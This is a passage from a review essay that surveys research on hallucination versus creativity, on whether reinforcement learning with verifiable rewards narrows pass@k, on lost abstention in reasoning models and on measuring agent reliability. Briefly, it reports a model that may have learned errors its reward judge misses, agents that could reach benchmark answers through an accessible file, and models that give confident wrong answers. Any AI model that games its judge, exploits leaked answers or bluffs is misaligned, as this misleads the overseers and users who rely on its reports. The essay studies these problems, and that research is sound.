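The measures could produce much of this pattern. Suppose one layer gives the same right answer 50 times, so it scores 1 for creativity and has no errors. Another layer gives 20 wrong responses and 30 right ones, which cover ten different answers, so it scores 10 for creativity and has a 40% error rate. Spreading probability over more answers will often raise both the creativity score and the error rate, even if the second layer contains no better ideas. The correct answers are also already known, so the test measures how broadly a model recalls facts rather than whether it can find new ones.

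### Three methods of reducing hallucination

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on creativity of three methods other researchers had developed to reduce hallucination. They expected all three to reduce creativity.

In chain of verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. Contrasting layers (DoLa) subtracts an early layer's predictions from the final layer's, on the theory that later layers hold more factual knowledge. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt.

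The programming test used 199 competition problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and banned up to five techniques per problem. Convergent creativity was the share of programs that passed every test and avoided the banned techniques. For divergent creativity, let $T$ be the set of techniques in a model's program and $H$ the set that appears in any of the human solutions. The score is the average of

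$$\frac{|T\setminus H|}{|T|}$$

so a program with five techniques, one of which no human used, scores 20%. The other test asked for stories that met between 7 and 39 requirements. There the convergent score combined coherence with the share of requirements met, and the divergent score measured how rarely a story repeated short sequences of words.

The tests used models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, five for the programs and three for the stories. The table shows the approximate change in divergent creativity relative to the same model without the method.

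| Method | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| Contrasting layers | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below zero | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | not tested |

These are relative changes, so a 12.5% rise would move a score from 20% to 22.5%. The smallest model, Llama 1B, had the largest gain from verification and the largest loss from contrasting layers. Many of the other effects, averaged over three runs, were only a percent or two and could be noise. Convergent creativity hardly changed with any method.

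Banerjee and colleagues suggest that verification helps because asking questions makes a model consider more solutions. But verification also gives the model a second draft, which might explain the improvement by itself. They didn't test a revision without verification questions, which would have separated the two explanations. They suspect that retrieval helped little because the search returned programming tutorials, which were a poor match for problems written as short stories.

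The gains from verification are evidence against a general rule that reducing hallucination reduces originality. However, the researchers didn't measure hallucination on either test. Verification may have reduced false statements in other studies but not here, and the share of correct programs barely changed, so there is no sign that verification made the models more accurate. The divergent score also averages over all programs, including those that fail their tests, so a broken program that uses many unusual techniques still scores high.

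A follow-up experiment is better evidence that the two kinds of creativity can be changed separately. Banerjee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to write a divergent program. They trained only on correct programs, so that the classifiers wouldn't learn to detect incoherence instead of originality. The early layers predicted divergence best, which may be why subtracting an early layer reduces it. When the researchers amplified the five most predictive layers and suppressed the five least predictive, divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder models without lowering the share of correct programs. The classifiers had to be trained on the model's own programs, since those trained on Llama's had no effect on Qwen-Coder.

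### Training a model for both

A model might also lose originality simply because its training stopped rewarding originality. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HARPO* on Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. They trained one version only to avoid hallucination, here meaning claims that a source document didn't support. Its score on a creative-writing benchmark fell from 16.95% to 9.74%, which is consistent with the trade-off.

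They trained another version with rewards for both creativity and accuracy. A judge model marked the unsupported passages in each response. A response with none earned one point plus a reward for writing quality. A response with any lost points in proportion to the length of those passages and got no credit for style. Creative-writing tasks made up 95% of the training data at the start and 5% at the end. This version's creative-writing score rose to 27.54%, while its hallucination rate on questions about news articles fell from 3.29% to 1.02%.

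So the damage in the first version came at least partly from what its training left out. A trade-off could still appear at higher levels of performance, because a small model with room to improve on both measures can do so before it reaches any limit. The same experiments contain hints of one. A simpler method that added the two rewards together produced better creative writing but more hallucinations in summaries, and changing the order of the training data also improved one while worsening the other.

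The hallucination figures need some caution because the judge that measured them also gave the rewards during training. On a separate test with human labels, it caught only 72% of the responses that contained hallucinations, so the model may have learned partly to make errors the judge misses. Yu and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

### Useful and defective hallucinations

If some hallucinations contain good ideas, a fairer test of a method would measure whether it removes the bad hallucinations and keeps the good ones. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended problems from ten scientific fields and collected ten short answers to each. Language models rated every answer from 1 to 5. An answer counted as an "intelligent hallucination" if it scored at least 4 for originality, 4 for value and 3 for feasibility. It counted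 as "defective" if it had no innovative or practical value and contained factual errors, contradictions or serious violations of scientific principles. Human annotators checked the classifications.

The name is misleading, because an answer can meet the first definition without containing anything false. The category consists of ideas that the judges found original, valuable and feasible. The table shows the share of intelligent answers, then defective ones, for four of the models.

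| Model | Standard prompt | With retrieval | Looser prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.6% / 1.2% | 49.0% / 0.2% | 71.1% / 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.6% / 1.3% | 7.9% / 0.1% | 18.6% / 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.2% / 8.7% | 4.7% / 5.8% | 6.3% / 4.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.9% / 5.0% | 1.7% / 3.5% | 8.3% / 2.6% |

Retrieval reduced both intelligent and defective answers in all six models, as expected from a trade-off. A looser prompt that emphasised innovation and value increased intelligent answers and reduced defective ones in all six. Whether there is a trade-off therefore depends on the method.

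The looser prompt slightly lowered feasibility ratings for every model. It also asked for the qualities that the judges were rating, so some of the gain may be in how the answers sounded. Nobody tested the ideas in a laboratory, and a 70-token limit kept each answer to a few sentences.

### Imagination and hallucination across 79 models

Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?*, scored each response for both creativity and accuracy. They gave 79 models from 18 companies the same 80 tasks. They computed the scores with a fixed set of calculations and did not use a language model as a judge.

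The imagination score rewards new content that the prompt permits, and the hallucination score counts content that the prompt rules out. In one task, every cup remembers the last drink poured into it, but the world is otherwise normal. A model suggested that people would stop sharing cups and that baristas would check a cup's memory before refilling it. Both ideas follow from the premise. In another task, footsteps leave a faint glow for a minute, and a model described floors that enhance the glow and security systems that detect it. That answer also got a top score for imagination, but it counted as a serious hallucination because the prompt allowed no further magic. Hallucination here therefore mostly means breaking the rules of a task rather than making up facts, such as a person's birthday.

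The correlation between the two scores was −0.41, on a scale from −1 to 1, so models with more imaginative answers tended to hallucinate less. The correlation would be positive if greater imagination led to more hallucination and models differed mainly in how much of each they produced.

A likely explanation is that more capable models do better on both. When Tang and colleagues controlled for capability, the correlation shrank to −0.09, close to zero. But that control may remove too much. For models without a public leaderboard score, they measured capability by performance on the other imagination tasks, so the calculation partly controls for imagination itself.

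The study also correlated each of seven kinds of imagination with each of nine kinds of hallucination, using three versions of the scores. Of the 189 correlations, 23 remained significant after correcting for capability and multiple testing, and 22 of those were negative. They cover only nine pairs, because most pairs appear in more than one version. In one pair, models that were better at drawing analogies were less likely to treat details of the analogy as literal facts.

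Some of this negative correlation comes from the scoring method. Two of the three versions reduce the imagination score when an answer breaks the rules, and one of those also subtracts part of the hallucination score from it, which pushes the correlation downwards. Human raters agreed reasonably well with each score separately, but the correlation between their own ratings of imagination and hallucination was only −0.14. The confidence interval ran from −0.37 to 0.11, which includes zero, so their ratings didn't confirm that the two are related.

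The 21 models the researchers classed as frontier didn't differ clearly from the other 58 on either measure. This is weak evidence that the two groups are equal, because differences between models accounted for only 0.4% of the variation in imagination scores. Differences between tasks accounted for nearly three quarters.

Tang and colleagues conclude that imagination is an "antidote" to hallucination. As they acknowledge in their limitations, a comparison between models can't support that causal claim. It also can't rule out a trade-off within each model.

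### What temperature explains

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Under its formula, temperature changes how much more likely the top choice is than the others, but never the order of the choices, so its reputation as a dial between accuracy and creativity is only partly right. For the earlier example of a model that gives three possible continuations probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the table shows the model's chance of being right if the correct continuation is the first or the second.

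| Temperature | Correct continuation is the first | Correct continuation is the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 20% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 33% |

Lowering the temperature improves accuracy when the model's first choice is right and reduces it when that choice is wrong. At temperature zero, the model in the right-hand column fails on every attempt. At 0.5, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Some randomness is therefore necessary for a search that repeats the same prompt.

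Models' first choices are often wrong. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put roughly 22,000 factual questions to ten models with 7 to 14 billion parameters at temperature zero. The models got between 42% and 62% of them wrong. The researchers then took the errors that chat-trained models had made with at least 95% confidence and sampled ten new answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7. In 68% of cases the model repeated the same false answer. Errors with such a high probability were bound to recur often, and lowering the temperature can't remove them for the same reason. It can even make errors harder to detect. *HACK* (2025) measures certainty by how well repeated answers agree, and more of the hallucinations looked certain at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1.

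High temperatures don't reliably produce creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) found that raising the temperature slightly increased the novelty of stories but reduced their coherence more. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) requires text to be both original and good. By that standard, raising the temperature helped at first and then hurt, and the best setting varied by task. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that more randomness reduced repetition in factual lists but increased hallucinations and yielded fewer correct facts.

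Yang and colleagues' results suggest that lowering the temperature reduces intelligent and defective answers by different proportions. When they reduced it from 1.0 to 0.4, GPT-4o's intelligent answers fell from 9.6% to 7.1%, a loss of about a quarter, and its defective ones fell from 1.3% to 0.6%, a loss of about half. GPT-4o-mini lost a quarter of its intelligent answers but only a tenth of its defective ones. If the trade-off between creativity and accuracy were fixed, both kinds of answer would have fallen by the same proportion.

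Much of the variety in a model's output comes from sources other than temperature. The looser prompt nearly doubled GPT-4o's share of intelligent answers at the same temperature. In the August campaign on the Riemann hypothesis, Claude's subagents explored different approaches because each had a different brief. Differences between models also persist when the temperature changes. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), models kept much the same ranking on the unrelated-words test at temperatures of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. When Tang and colleagues reran 43 of their models at temperature zero, the correlation between imagination and hallucination strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72, so random word choice can't have produced it. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good answers, can also reduce variety.

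### From creativity tests to discoveries

These experiments are good evidence that some methods can reduce hallucination without reducing originality. They are much weaker evidence about discovery. The studies that changed a model's training or internal workings used models with at most 70 billion parameters, and usually far fewer. Larger models may have less room to improve on both measures at once, or may be better at telling good guesses from bad ones. Automated judges are another weakness, since a judge that can't tell a deep idea from an impressive-sounding one will reward both. The tasks are also far from research, since a programming technique that none of 30 competitors used may still be well known to other programmers.

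A direct test would be to train a copy of one strong model to hallucinate less while answering just as often, then compare how many open problems the copy and the original solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of Bloom's Erdős conjectures on a single attempt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3% to 2%, researchers would need about 3,800 attempts with each version, even if all the attempts were independent. At the benchmark's limit of $300 per attempt, the test would cost up to $2.3 million. It would cost much less with easier problems that can be checked automatically, because detecting the same proportional fall takes fewer attempts when the success rate is higher.

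## Whether training for consistent answers narrows what a model can reach

Researchers have run a version of this test on problems whose answers a computer can check. They train a model on such problems, then give the versions from before and after training hundreds of attempts at each problem in a new set and compare how many problems each version solves. The training method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is one of the main ways developers teach models to reason before answering. It rewards each correct answer, so it should make a model more reliable. Researchers disagree about whether it also lowers the model's peak.

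### How the training works

RLVR usually starts from a base model, which has been through pretraining and nothing else. For each training problem, the model makes a group of attempts, often eight. A verifier gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A popular version of the method, GRPO, then compares each attempt with its group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

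Here $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. The adjusted model then makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The verifier doesn't provide solutions, so training can only reinforce methods the model has already tried.

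A toy task shows how training for consistent answers can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose ten problems look alike to a model. Method A solves six of them and method B solves the other four. Before training, the model uses A on 70% of its attempts, B on 10% and something useless on the rest. A succeeds more often, so training reinforces it on all ten problems.

| | Uses A | Uses B | pass@1 | pass@64 |
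|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 10% | 46% | almost 100% |
| After training | 99.9% | 0.1% | 60% | 62% |

The trained model solves more problems on the first attempt but now rarely solves the four that need B. This is close to the best result its reward allows if the model can't tell which problems need B, because always using A then gives the highest possible pass@1. A model that learned to recognise those problems could reach 100% on both measures, so the trade-off comes from the model's failure to tell the problems apart.

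Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, observed a similar loss in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4×7−(9−5) and 4×9−5−7 work. A computer can list every solution, so Zhou and Li could see which ones disappeared as they trained a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all solutions found in 320 attempts |
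|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

Pass@1 and pass@256 both rose at first, partly because the untrained model rarely wrote its answers in the required format. After step 50, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while pass@256 fell by 21 points. The final model still solved more puzzles in 256 attempts than the untrained one, so whether training narrowed its reach depends on which earlier version it is compared with.

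The late model could still complete many of the lost solutions but rarely started them. On its own, it completed solutions with rarely chosen openings only 1.8% of the time. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, which was the first number and operator (such as "4 ×"), that rose to 21.2%. Blending some of the late model's layers with those from step 50 increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering pass@1.

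### When base models overtake their trained versions

The dispute began with Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 8B, on six mathematics benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to the AIME, an American competition. They also tested programming and visual reasoning, mostly with models that had already had some fine-tuning.

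The trained versions were well ahead on a single attempt. With more attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them, usually between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model could solve 23. Its trained version could solve 19 of those 23 and no others.

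Longer training increased the loss. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that Yue and colleagues kept out of its training.

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement came in the first 150 training steps, and most of the decline came later. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and three of them left pass@256 on these problems slightly above the base model's. The curves crossed partly because the trained model got worse, but also because retries raised the base model's score from 10% to 69%.

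Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but doesn't teach it new ones. They also raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the trained model still fell behind at large $k$, so less random word choice can't fully explain the gap. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, 2025) describes how learning to solve some problems makes correct solutions to others less likely, much as in the toy task.

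Training can make a model's answers less varied without reducing the number of problems it can solve, because a model that loses one way to solve a problem may still have others. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter base model began its answers in 15.6 distinct ways on average and the trained version in 3.2, yet their pass@256 on two years of AIME problems was almost the same, at 63.7% and 63.0%. A hybrid that selectively adopted the trained model's choices was nearly as accurate as the trained model on one attempt, and its pass@256 reached 70.0%. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) likewise found that training made a model's answers to school arithmetic problems less varied without a detectable change in pass@8 or pass@32.

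### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Some of the base models' success at large $k$ could therefore be luck.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a stricter measure that counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with its trained version, using a smaller reasoning model to judge each solution several times. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the trained model stayed ahead on this measure up to 1,024 attempts.

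Guessing probably explains much of the base model's lead after many attempts on the AIME, but not its lead everywhere. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement even by the stricter measure, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the benchmark's physics problems and less uniform answers. Yue and colleagues had also checked the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school arithmetic problems the models could solve. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. They also found that, after enough attempts, the base model overtook the trained model in programming, where a program has to pass a set of tests and a lucky guess almost never does.

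### Too much training on solved problems

Another reply was that the early experiments had stopped too soon. ProRL (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained for longer and on more varied tasks, and reported reasoning patterns that the base model had not shown. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL also reported some loss in pass@k. Longer training therefore doesn't prevent the loss by itself, and in Yue and colleagues' experiment it made the loss worse.

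Whether extra training narrows what a model can reach may depend on which problems it uses. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 passes. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, the model was solving nearly two thirds of the training problems on at least seven of eight attempts. More practice on those problems could hardly improve its accuracy, but it kept concentrating probability on the solutions the model already produced most often.

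The formula for pass@k shows how little such practice can add. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k by

$$k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

times as much. For $k=256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is one in a thousand and practically zero when $p$ is one in eight. A problem that the model solves on just one of eight training attempts is therefore probably already safe as far as pass@256 is concerned. Nearly all the possible gains come from problems on which all eight attempts fail, and those are exactly the ones from which GRPO learns nothing.

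Several methods from 2025 change the reward or the size of the updates to favour pass@k. Chen and colleagues' own version gives each problem a weight based on the formula above and ignores problems that the model already solves often. When all eight attempts fail, their method makes those failed attempts less likely, which moves probability to other approaches. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, the results were:

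| Version | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.5% | 78.5% |
| Training that gives successes less weight than failures | 38.2% | 74.6% |
| The same, weighted towards unsolved problems | 37.1% | 78.5% |

The weighting recovered the whole loss in pass@256 but lowered pass@1 by about one point. On three other benchmarks, pass@256 was slightly or substantially above the base model's. This is good evidence that the loss comes from how developers choose training problems, and that they can avoid most of it while keeping most of the gain in reliability. However, the evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model.

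Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed on all 256 attempts. Ordinary training made some of them solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. Some of the changes in both directions must be due to chance, since a model that solves a problem once in 370 attempts on average has an even chance of failing 256 times in a row. Still, training can make new problems solvable while the total number of solvable problems falls.

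Teaching the model new solutions has a larger effect. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RLVR lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. The researchers then tried three rounds of a different method. Each round showed the model a stronger model's solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of its ability, then applied the usual training. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above that of the base models. Some of this gain comes from the stronger model's solutions, because Yue and colleagues had already found that training on such solutions raises the whole pass@k curve.

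### Larger models and longer tasks

The evidence from larger models is more favourable to RLVR. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) worked with a 36-billion-parameter model at ByteDance. They fine-tuned it on worked examples, then used RLVR to teach it first to judge whether programs were correct and then to write them. They tested the model after each stage on 456 problems from programming competitions.

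Learning to judge programs raised pass@1 from about 20% to 26%, but pass@256 stayed between 57% and 59%. Learning to write programs raised pass@1 to about 38% and pass@256 to 73%. That increase in pass@256 represents more than 60 additional problems, and lucky guesses can't explain it because every program had to pass the tests. However, the gain is measured against the fine-tuned model, so if fine-tuning had already narrowed the range of problems the model could solve, some of the gain could come from regaining lost ability.

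Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trained a far larger model, with just over a trillion parameters. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) plots the average result and the best of several attempts over the course of RLVR, and both rise, with no sign of a trade-off. Cursor sells the model and used its own tasks for part of the test, so an outside replication would be valuable. Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice, which fits Chen and colleagues' account well because it leaves less opportunity to overtrain on solved problems.

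Some of the evidence for expansion uses too few attempts. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained search agent scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. That is a large gain in efficiency, but in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model usually overtook the trained one only beyond sixteen attempts, so this result can't rule out that KARL's base model would overtake with more. The evidence for narrowing can be thin too. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) concludes that RLVR "does not expand" a model because pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, but in a set of 30 problems that drop would amount to a single problem.

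Part of the disagreement may arise because some studies use tasks with many steps. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained small models, mainly with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to write code, use tools and navigate a grid over several turns. The trained agents stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) even found a crossing in the opposite direction on one type of task. The trained agent scored slightly below its base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) but four points above it with 64 attempts.

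Zhu and colleagues looked for the source of the advantage by putting the base and trained models in the same situations and comparing their next moves. The trained model made the better move in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the navigation ones. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. After the same mistakes, the trained model completed 38.5% of the programming tasks and the base model completed 22.9%. So the training mostly taught the agents to recover from errors, which takes extra turns. When the researchers allowed only a few turns, the advantage shrank and on some tasks reversed.

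Each of the trained model's actions was also fairly plausible for the base model, but the base model was much less likely to produce the whole sequence. Suppose a task needs 20 particular steps and a base model takes each with a probability of 50%. It completes the sequence about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is around 0.02%. If training raises the probability of each step to 90%, the model succeeds on 12% of attempts and almost certainly at least once in 256. The training has only made existing steps more likely, but a test would probably need millions of attempts to show that the base model could already solve the task. Whether the change looks like "sharpening" or "expansion" therefore depends on how many attempts the test allows.

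For recalling facts, sharpening is probably most of what RLVR can do, because a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers gives little information about a fact the model doesn't know, such as someone's birthday. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that trained models had a clear lead on factual questions up to 64 attempts, but that the gap narrowed as attempts approached 256. The training had made rarely produced facts easier to obtain.

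In February 2026, the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* still called the debate unresolved. The claim that RLVR can never extend a model's reach now looks too strong, given the results in programming and with agents. A narrower claim is well supported, that repeated training on a fixed set of mathematics problems often makes small models lose some of their rarer solutions. It isn't clear why the two groups of results differ, because the studies of larger models also used different tasks, training data and starting points.

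Nobody outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can run the test on their leading models of late 2026, because the companies don't release the base versions. Indirect evidence suggests that any loss is smaller than the gains from other changes between releases. For example, both pass@3 and pass^3 rose on Claw-Eval's office tasks from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8. This comparison can't show how much higher peak performance would have been with different training.

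### What reasoning training does to abstention

RLVR may also make a model less cautious. The usual reward gives nothing for "I don't know", and GRPO turns that zero into a penalty. Suppose that one of eight attempts is a lucky guess, one is an abstention and six are wrong. GRPO scores the guess +2.65 and the abstention −0.38, the same as the wrong answers, so training makes the guess more likely and the abstention less likely. The training problems normally all have answers, so the model never sees a case in which declining would have been right.

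If wrong answers instead earned −1 and abstentions 0, the average reward in the same group would be −0.625. The abstention would then score above average, so training would make it more likely, though it would still reinforce the lucky guess more.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the loss of caution that this reasoning predicts. It tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including some with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models worse at abstaining by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects they had trained on. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model from the same year, answered nearly every SimpleQA question and got most of them wrong.

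The models may have had the information they needed to abstain. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models' internal activity differed between solvable and unsolvable problems, but that the models often answered the unsolvable ones anyway. If a model already has this information, a developer has to teach it to use the information, which should be easier than teaching it to recognize unsolvable problems in the first place.

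Later models show that a model can reason and still be cautious. GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, but it abstained on most of the same questions. On AA-Omniscience, Gemini 4 Carbon declined most of the questions it couldn't answer.

But the problem hasn't gone away. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained far less than Gemini on that test, and Mythos 5.1 abstained less than the model it replaced. These results come from questions that have answers, so they don't show how well the newest models handle the impossible or incomplete ones in AbstentionBench. They do show that caution now varies widely among models that can all solve hard problems, which suggests that it depends more on how developers train the models than on an unavoidable side effect of reasoning.

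## Whether more capable models are also more reliable

Besides using reinforcement learning, developers make models more capable by increasing their size, training data and computing power, and by fine-tuning them to follow instructions. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) examined how these changes affected the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM model families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They tested the models on five kinds of task, including addition, anagrams and science questions, and had people judge how hard the questions were.

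The larger and more heavily tuned models gave more right answers. But early models often avoided questions they couldn't answer, while later ones tended to give plausible wrong answers, and people checking them frequently missed the errors. The models did better on questions that people found easy, yet they made some errors at every level of difficulty. "Less reliable" in the paper's title refers to these two problems, not to a drop in the share of right answers. According to Ecosyste.ms' *llm-reliability*, a copy of the project's code page, both problems persisted in OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

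Later models have overturned the claim that more capable models answer everything, since GPT-5-mini and Gemini 4 Carbon both abstained often. The claim that capable models still make easy mistakes has held up better, since even the leader on Humanity's First Exam gets some elementary questions wrong. However, making no errors at all is a strict standard, and a model can miss it while making far fewer errors than its predecessors.

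### Four dimensions of reliability

In February 2026, a team at Princeton University released a much broader study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It took four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve metrics. The first version covered 14 models released over 18 months, and the final version covers 15 models over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

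Rabanser and colleagues tested the agents on GAIA, a set of 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark mentioned earlier. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the rest. Each agent tried every task five times under identical conditions, with the temperature at zero where the model allowed it. The researchers also tested the agents with reworded instructions, changed data formats and tools that failed 20% of the time, and had them rate their own confidence after finishing.

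| Dimension | What the metrics measure | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether outcomes, actions and costs repeat across identical runs | Outcomes often differ; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Faults and formats do little harm; rewording still hurts many models |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches results | Average confidence is more accurate; telling successes from failures has not improved on GAIA |
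| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how serious the harm is | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

*New Paper*, an essay by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on the first version of the study, reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75%. Reliability had risen only modestly over the 18 months, while accuracy had risen substantially. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, shows small reliability gains for newer models on τ-bench, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. For the final version, the team closed three routes agents could have used to reach GAIA's answers, including a file in a directory that the agents could open.

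### What the consistency score counts

Outcome consistency is meant to run from 1, when every run of a task has the same result, to 0, when half the runs succeed. Let $\hat p$ be the share of a task's $K$ runs that succeed. The original formula took the sample variance of the results, divided it by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ and subtracted the ratio from 1. For any task with mixed results, this gives

$$1-\frac{\frac{K}{K-1}\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}{\hat p(1-\hat p)}=1-\frac{K}{K-1}=-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

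With five runs, the formula gives −0.25 for every task with mixed results, and the researchers' code raised that to zero. Tasks with the same result in all five runs have no variance and scored 1. The average was therefore the share of tasks with unanimous results, so "30% to 75%" means that the agents got the same result five times on 30% to 75% of tasks.

Four readers spotted the mistake, and the final version uses

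$$C=(2\hat p-1)^2=1-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{0.25}$$

The new formula works because it removes the factor $K/(K-1)$ and also changes the denominator to 0.25, the largest variance a pass/fail result can have. The dashboard lists the factor as the cause of the problem, but removing it alone would have made the ratio exactly 1, and every mixed task would still have scored zero.

| Successes in five runs | Original score | Corrected score |
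|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 4 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 or 3 | 0 | 0.04 |

The corrected score is still close to a count of unanimous tasks, though a task where one of the five results differs earns about a third of a point. The score is also directly related to the reliability gap. For two attempts, the gap between pass@2 and pass^2 is $2p(1-p)$, and consistency equals one minus twice that gap. With only five runs, the score is slightly too high for an inconsistent agent. An agent that succeeds on exactly half its attempts averages 0.2 instead of zero, because four or five of its results will sometimes match by chance.

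Measures of consistency treat a model that always fails the same as one that always succeeds. *SWE-NFI* (2026) describes a coding agent built on GPT-4.1 that scored 0.0 for its improvements to programs in all five runs.

### Whether reliability lags behind accuracy

The dashboard's overall score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately, because an average could hide a rare disaster. The table shows five of the 15 agents.

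| Rank for reliability | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 50.3% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| 11 | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 15 | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

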